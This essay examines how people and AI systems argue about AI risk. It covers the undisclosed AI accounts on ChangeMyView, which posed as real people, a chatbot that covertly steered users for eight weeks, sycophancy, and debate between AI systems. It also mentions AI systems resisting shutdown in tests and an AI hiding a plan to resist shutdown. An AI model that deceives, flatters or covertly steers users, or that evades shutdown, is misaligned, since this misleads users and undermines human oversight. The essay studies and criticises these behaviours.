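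Newcomers may learn more from a group's existing conversation than from its rules. *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, by Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak, examined political communities on Reddit with distinctive levels of toxicity. Newcomers adjusted to the local level in their first comment, compared with how they wrote elsewhere. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which covers 5,225 communities, members thought better of how their community was run after it added a rule, but this wore off in about six months. Rules about what members should do were among those most strongly associated with approval.

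These studies measured behaviour, participation and attitudes, not whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. They justify short, enforced rules as a way to get more people talking, which is useful if some of them know something the others don't.

### Can good manners protect bad arguments?

Critics of civility rules worry that a calm speaker with a weak case can accuse an angry opponent of bad manners instead of answering. The rules may also be harder on alarmed people, since someone who expects their children to die from AI has to hide more feeling to sound calm than someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1%. None of the experiments described here measured whether civility rules silence alarmed people.

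Moderators can avoid much of the problem by forbidding insults but allowing strong feelings and blunt criticism. "I think this company may get my children killed" is frightening, but it doesn't insult anyone. Having no rules would also silence people, if those who see a discussion as toxic tend to stay quiet.

Hedging can also hide what a speaker thinks. "There may be some potential for serious outcomes" could come from someone who thinks the probability is 1% or someone who thinks it is 80%. Stating one probability and the reason for it is more informative than adding "perhaps" to every sentence. But "23%" suggests a calculation that may never have taken place. Muehlhauser's answer is to give the number and say that it is unstable or based on intuition.

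Honest, polite people may also lose. An earlier essay by Alexander (recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) quotes a critic who found it "darkly amusing and sad" that people who prize winning keep losing and won't change their tactics. Alexander later answered that symmetric methods win only by luck. Each side will sometimes have the better speaker, so over time each should win about half of the contests.

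That estimate seems too high for a side with less money, which would probably win less than half the time. This makes Alexander's case stronger for campaigners who face large AI companies, because they have the most to gain from methods that depend on being right. The case is weaker for someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years and can't wait for slow methods. Alexander denies that rhetoric is a long-term solution, but he doesn't ask people to give it up while their opponents use it.

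Practice at answering objections can make even an honest speaker more persuasive without making them more accurate. Someone who has won arguments against a hundred amateurs may feel surer of a 90% estimate without having learned anything new about AI. Keeping a public record of shorter-term forecasts would help, because a forecast about next year's AI systems can turn out wrong no matter how well its author argues.

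Some people, including Bensinger's reviewer, think a strict ban on misleading others goes too far. The reviewer prefers the standard of an "intent to inform", and might steer someone from a true but useless model to a less accurate but more practical one. For example, a speaker might tell a newcomer that an AI system "wants" to avoid shutdown, because the word helps the newcomer predict what the system will do even if it may be inaccurate. A speaker who would be embarrassed to explain the simplification afterwards probably hasn't met that standard.

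### Rewriting a hostile exchange

Two readers might argue like this under an article about AI. The sceptic writes, "Typical doomer fantasy. The risk is zero, because we'd just turn it off." The worried reader answers, "Only an idiot would trust the off switch. The risk is obviously 90%, and every serious researcher knows it."

The sceptic could instead write, "I'd put the risk below 1%, because I expect people to notice a dangerous system and turn it off. I haven't read much about shutdown tests. If a system copied itself and evaded shutdown outside a test, I'd raise my estimate to about 5%."

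The worried reader could answer, "I'd put it at about 90%, although AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Turning a system off would work if it ran on one machine and misbehaved openly, but not if it had already copied itself elsewhere. AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, and a far more capable one would probably do the same. If by 2030 nobody has seen a system copy itself and evade shutdown outside a test, I'd lower my estimate to about 70%."

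| Change | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Neither reader insults the other | Evidence that insults make a speaker less liked; otherwise ethics, since rude messages persuaded about as well |
| Both give a probability as their own estimate | Evidence from forecasts on other subjects |
| The worried reader still says 90% | Ethics, since a more moderate number would misstate the reader's view |
| The worried reader corrects the claim about researchers | Ethics, since the 5% figure may reassure the audience |
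| The worried reader hedges the prediction but not the test results | Evidence about where to place hedges |
| The worried reader says when an off switch would work, then when it wouldn't | Evidence that answering an objection helps slightly on average |
| The sceptic admits to not having read much | Mostly ethics, with some evidence that admitting limits builds trust |
| Both say what would change their estimate | Ethics, since double crux is untested |

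The rewritten exchange probably wouldn't bring the two readers much closer. If nobody has seen such a system by 2030, the worried reader will be at 70% and the sceptic will still be below 1%. But the sceptic now knows which part of the off-switch argument the worried reader rejects, and either of them can look up the shutdown tests.

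## How should AI systems argue with the people who use them?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI system can do both at once, for example by making a sound argument while pretending to be a human who has lived through the problem. Researchers at the University of Zurich had AI systems do this on the forum ChangeMyView.

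### Undisclosed AI comments on ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling the forum's users or moderators. Their anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

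| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Language models that saw only the post | 17% |
| Language models that also had a profile of the poster | 18% |
| A model trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The profile contained the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The profile made almost no difference, much like personalisation in the British policy experiments. Training a model on winning comments seems to have halved its success, although the trained version also used a different mix of models.

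The 3% human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, so a serious human opponent would do better. But the AI replies written with profiles also had a higher success rate than 98% of experts, meaning people with at least 30 earlier deltas.

A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people who didn't change their minds were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the AI's success rate. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though some comments may be follow-ups in the same discussion.

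Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience, which it didn't have, in 65%. It cited an outside source in 75%. It conceded or agreed with something in 73% and disagreed in 93%, so it must have done both in at least 65%. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which of these features helped comments win deltas, so the false identities may have contributed nothing.

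The false identities were a major reason people condemned the experiment. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

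The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impractical and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first. Indeed, they had already allowed Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery to run a randomised experiment on the forum. OpenAI had also tested its models' persuasiveness without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

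The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote that there was "no question" the experiment was unethical. Gilbert also worried that people might stop taking part in the forum if they suspected they were talking to bots.

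The principal investigator received a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands. The university at first defended publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they apologised. The short write-up is therefore the only account of the results, and it is weak evidence for any exact figure.

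### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot could also steer its own users covertly, without inventing a person. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

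The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. That 21-to-1 ratio is a little misleading, because the open conversation had about 11 times the effect when measured in standard deviations.

This doesn't show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so it probably made far fewer arguments. The number of factual claims in a conversation is among the best predictors of how much an AI persuades. An AI that hid its aim but discussed the policy at length might have done much better.

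The result helps answer Tadepalli's question of why AI persuasion is so hard to find outside experiments. Users decide what to talk about, and few ask a chatbot to change their politics. AI risk may be an exception, because people who use a chatbot may naturally ask it about AI.

A small effect can also matter when one company reaches many people. If a chatbot moved 1% of 100 million users from opposing a policy to supporting it, a million people would change sides. They wouldn't know the company wanted this, so they would have no reason to look for the other side's arguments. That is a good reason to forbid covert steering even if it sways only a small share of users.

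### What developers' rules and the law allow

OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values. Two of them, honesty and supporting human agency, bear directly on persuasion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

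An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific. OpenAI wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be objective by default, but still willing to explore other perspectives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers. They therefore don't show what a model should do in hard cases, such as an argument about human extinction.

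Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, forbids influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks would fail this test.

Google DeepMind's rule, by contrast, concerns what a model is able to do, so it gives little guidance on any single reply. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists abilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected.

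Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An AI that deceived someone into a higher p(doom) would rarely meet all these conditions, because a changed opinion usually isn't a harmful decision.

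| | User asks for an argument | User asks for the model's view | User asks for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model can explore the perspective | The model should be objective by default and truthful about its uncertainty | The model shouldn't steer the user with an agenda |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should be willing to make the strongest case, even for a view it doesn't hold | Claude can give its view, or decline while acknowledging that it has one | Claude generally shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues |
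| DeepMind's threshold | No rule for single replies | No rule for single replies | No rule for single replies |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Legal unless manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | The same | The same |

Both companies let businesses that build on their models change many of the defaults, within limits, so the same model may give a user a balanced answer in one app and a one-sided answer in another. The models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI itself says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

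Even a model that follows the rules can persuade by accident. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even though the model had no explicit instructions to persuade. Compared with a control group, opinions moved 0.96 points on a scale from −5 to 5 in one condition and 0.38 points in the opposite direction in another. Telling a model not to argue for anything therefore may not keep its users' opinions from changing.

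### Do labels and warnings help?

Labelling text as AI-written is probably the most popular remedy, but it barely affects how persuasive the text is. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read public policy messages labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

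Labeling a message as AI-written may make people less guarded. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and to look for more information. This openness is welcome if the message is accurate, but it would also help a misleading message persuade people.

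Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them reduces its persuasiveness more than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested both notices on 60 British policy issues where AI had already proved persuasive. The AI label had only a small effect. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the AI less persuasive on every issue, by at least 2 points.

The consistency across issues is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used a statistical method that pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the overall average. Still, the average effect must be more than 2 points, which is a useful amount of protection for one on-screen sentence to provide.

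*Just the facts* also estimated a loss of about 2 points when an AI that argued against conspiracy theories announced its intent to persuade. The 95% credible interval ran from a loss of 6 to a gain of 2.5, so the study didn't detect a weakening, but its result is compatible with the previous one.

A warning about bias has a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. The conversation persuaded them 28% less when they had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. After reading that message, they also argued back more and were less receptive.

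In that experiment, the warning helped participants hold on to mistaken beliefs. A disclosure lowers trust in true and false claims alike, unless people respond by checking the claims. Disclosure is therefore a poor way to make beliefs more accurate, although people may still be entitled to know that a speaker wants something from them.

### Accuracy, length and balance

Telling a model to be accurate weakens its arguments for false claims more than its arguments for true ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the instruction weakened the case for conspiracy theories far more than the case against them. No other remedy tested so far has had such a one-sided effect. A model can still mislead people with true statements, so someone has to check the overall impression as well as each claim.

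Users can't do that checking by instinct. Costello and colleagues also found that participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, and came away trusting AI more. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore reward them for promoting conspiracy theories.

Shorter replies are easier to check, and moderate limits on length don't seem to make an AI less persuasive. In *Just the facts*, asking the model to be concise cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its claims from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, much tighter limits combined with long delays eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters, but those restrictions would make a chatbot annoying to use for anything else. Limiting length removes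 true claims along with false ones.

Presenting both sides has the least evidence behind it of the remedies, although it sounds like the fairest. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes that chatbots show users several perspectives, voiced by different personas, but acknowledges that the effect of varying these personas is understudied.

Balance is also hard to define. The AI Impacts poll suggests that a list of objections can lower people's estimates of AI risk even when nobody intends it to. Giving equal space to "AI will kill everyone" and "AI won't kill everyone" might leave a user thinking the chance is 50%, ten times the median estimate from AI researchers in 2023. A better rule would be to give each view the weight its evidence supports, but then somebody has to decide how strong the evidence is.

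### AI systems that agree with their users

People also worry about AI systems that agree with users too much, which researchers call "sycophancy". Jaidka and Ahmed cite research by Cheng and others that found leading models endorse users' actions substantially more often than people do. Users who received this approval were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship.

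An AI's agreement seems to have less effect on political opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI that was told either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make anyone more confident.

These findings may differ because they concern different topics. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may be unsure who was at fault, so an AI's approval can convince them they were right. The same approval adds little to a firm view on immigration, because the person has already heard plenty of people agree with it.

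If AI risk resembles immigration in this respect, a flattering chatbot wouldn't make a worried person much more worried, but it would still do harm by leaving out objections that might have changed their mind. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this, since people softened their views more when the chatbot argued against them than when it argued for the side they already held.

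### Two AI systems and a judge

A second AI could state the objections. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides who is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that even a judge who knew much less than the debaters would tend to reach the truth.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate between language models helps judges find the right answer. Judges had to answer questions about a story they couldn't read, while two language models that could read it argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

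Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In the British policy experiments, by contrast, the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. The AI in those experiments had no skilled opponent. A skilled opponent can attack false claims, which gives the side arguing for the truth an advantage it doesn't otherwise have.

The debaters could also quote passages that a program checked against the story, but nobody has an equivalent check for claims about the future of AI. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on other tasks and found that it helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

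Disagreements about AI risk contain both kinds of question. A debate could probably help a user find out what happened in a shutdown test, because if one system misdescribed the published report, the other would point to it. A debate is less likely to settle what a much more capable system would do, since neither side has a text to quote. Researchers also can't check whether the judges decided correctly, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

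### When the question is about AI

AI risk differs from most subjects because the company that trains a model has a stake in the answer. If people think AI is safe, they are more willing to buy it and less likely to demand strict laws. But talk of catastrophe can also make a product sound powerful, and established companies may cope with costly safety rules better than new competitors. So a developer's interest could bias a model's answers in either direction.

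Anthropic tries to address this in Claude's constitution by stating that the company's interests should receive no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. That is the right rule, but users can't see whether the training achieved it. Kauk found that language models put existential risk at 10%, twice the researchers' median, which suggests that the models aren't simply reassuring customers. The finding can't rule out bias, because nobody has an unbiased figure to compare it with.

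The figure also adds little evidence about the risk itself. Language models learn from human writing, including those surveys and years of argument about them, and developers then train the models further. Asking the same model five times, or five similar models once each, is not the same as consulting five independent experts.

When an AI system argues about AI risk, its own behavior is part of what is in question. If a user asks, "Would you resist being switched off?", a model that accepts shutdown would answer no, but so would a model that planned to resist and hide it. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's new Model Spec includes a section on human oversight, under which models shouldn't evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. A model trained on that rule will presumably answer no, which is evidence of how OpenAI trained it but much weaker evidence of what it would do.

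Persuasion could be part of the danger. Tadepalli describes a scenario in which an AI that can't yet act in the world by itself convinces people to act for it. Such an AI would have a reason to make people less worried, and calm, accurate-sounding answers would help it do that.

A model should therefore give users arguments and evidence they can check without trusting the model, such as a survey or an outside evaluator's report of a shutdown test. A user can accept the model's own probability estimate only by trusting its judgement, so when the model gives one, it should also say that its developer sells AI.

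The evidence on bias warnings suggests that such a statement would make the model less persuasive, even when it is right. That loss seems acceptable here, because the interest is real and users have no other protection against it. The chatbot that campaigners built to persuade people that AI is risky has an advantage here, because its users can tell what position it argues for.

### Asking whether AI will kill everyone

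Suppose a user writes, "Will AI kill everyone?" The replies below are invented, and each follows a different rule.

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agree with the user | "You're right to be scared. A lot of experts are." |
| Give both sides equal space | "Some researchers think a very capable system could escape human control. Others think people would notice in time and switch it off." |
| Give accurate information and no opinion | "Nobody knows. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of human power. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% and skilled generalist forecasters put it at 0.38%." |
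| Give an opinion if asked, and disclose the interest | The same figures, then, if the user asks for a view: "I'd say about 10%, but a company that sells AI trained me, and I can't tell how much that affects my answer." |
| Argue a side if asked | "Here is the strongest case that it will. I'm leaving out the replies to it, so ask me for those next." |
| Steer the user covertly | A neutral answer, followed by remarks about the danger whenever the user mentions technology in later weeks |

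The flattering reply is the worst of those that answer the question. Its claim that many experts are scared may be true, but the model produced it because the user seemed frightened, and would have given a sceptical user a different answer. The balanced reply is accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

The figures will affect users differently. The AI Impacts poll suggests that a median of 5% would reassure many members of the public, but that figure might alarm someone who had assumed the risk was zero. This isn't manipulation, because the model gives both people the same information and both can check it. If the user wants to understand the disagreement, though, the model should go further. It could add that worried experts expect a capable system to resist correction, while sceptics expect people to catch problems earlier, and then ask which of these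 the user finds harder to believe.

A one-sided case is acceptable when the user asked for it and knows what is missing. A student preparing for a debate, for example, needs a one-sided case. The same text would be objectionable if the model gave it in answer to an open question, even if every sentence in it were true.

Users can test a model for flattery by asking it the same question in two separate conversations. They could write "I'm terrified that AI will kill everyone. How likely is it?" in one and "This extinction stuff is all hype, isn't it? How likely is it really?" in the other. The model can reasonably be gentler with the frightened user, but if it answers 30% in one conversation and 1% in the other, users have no reason to trust either number.
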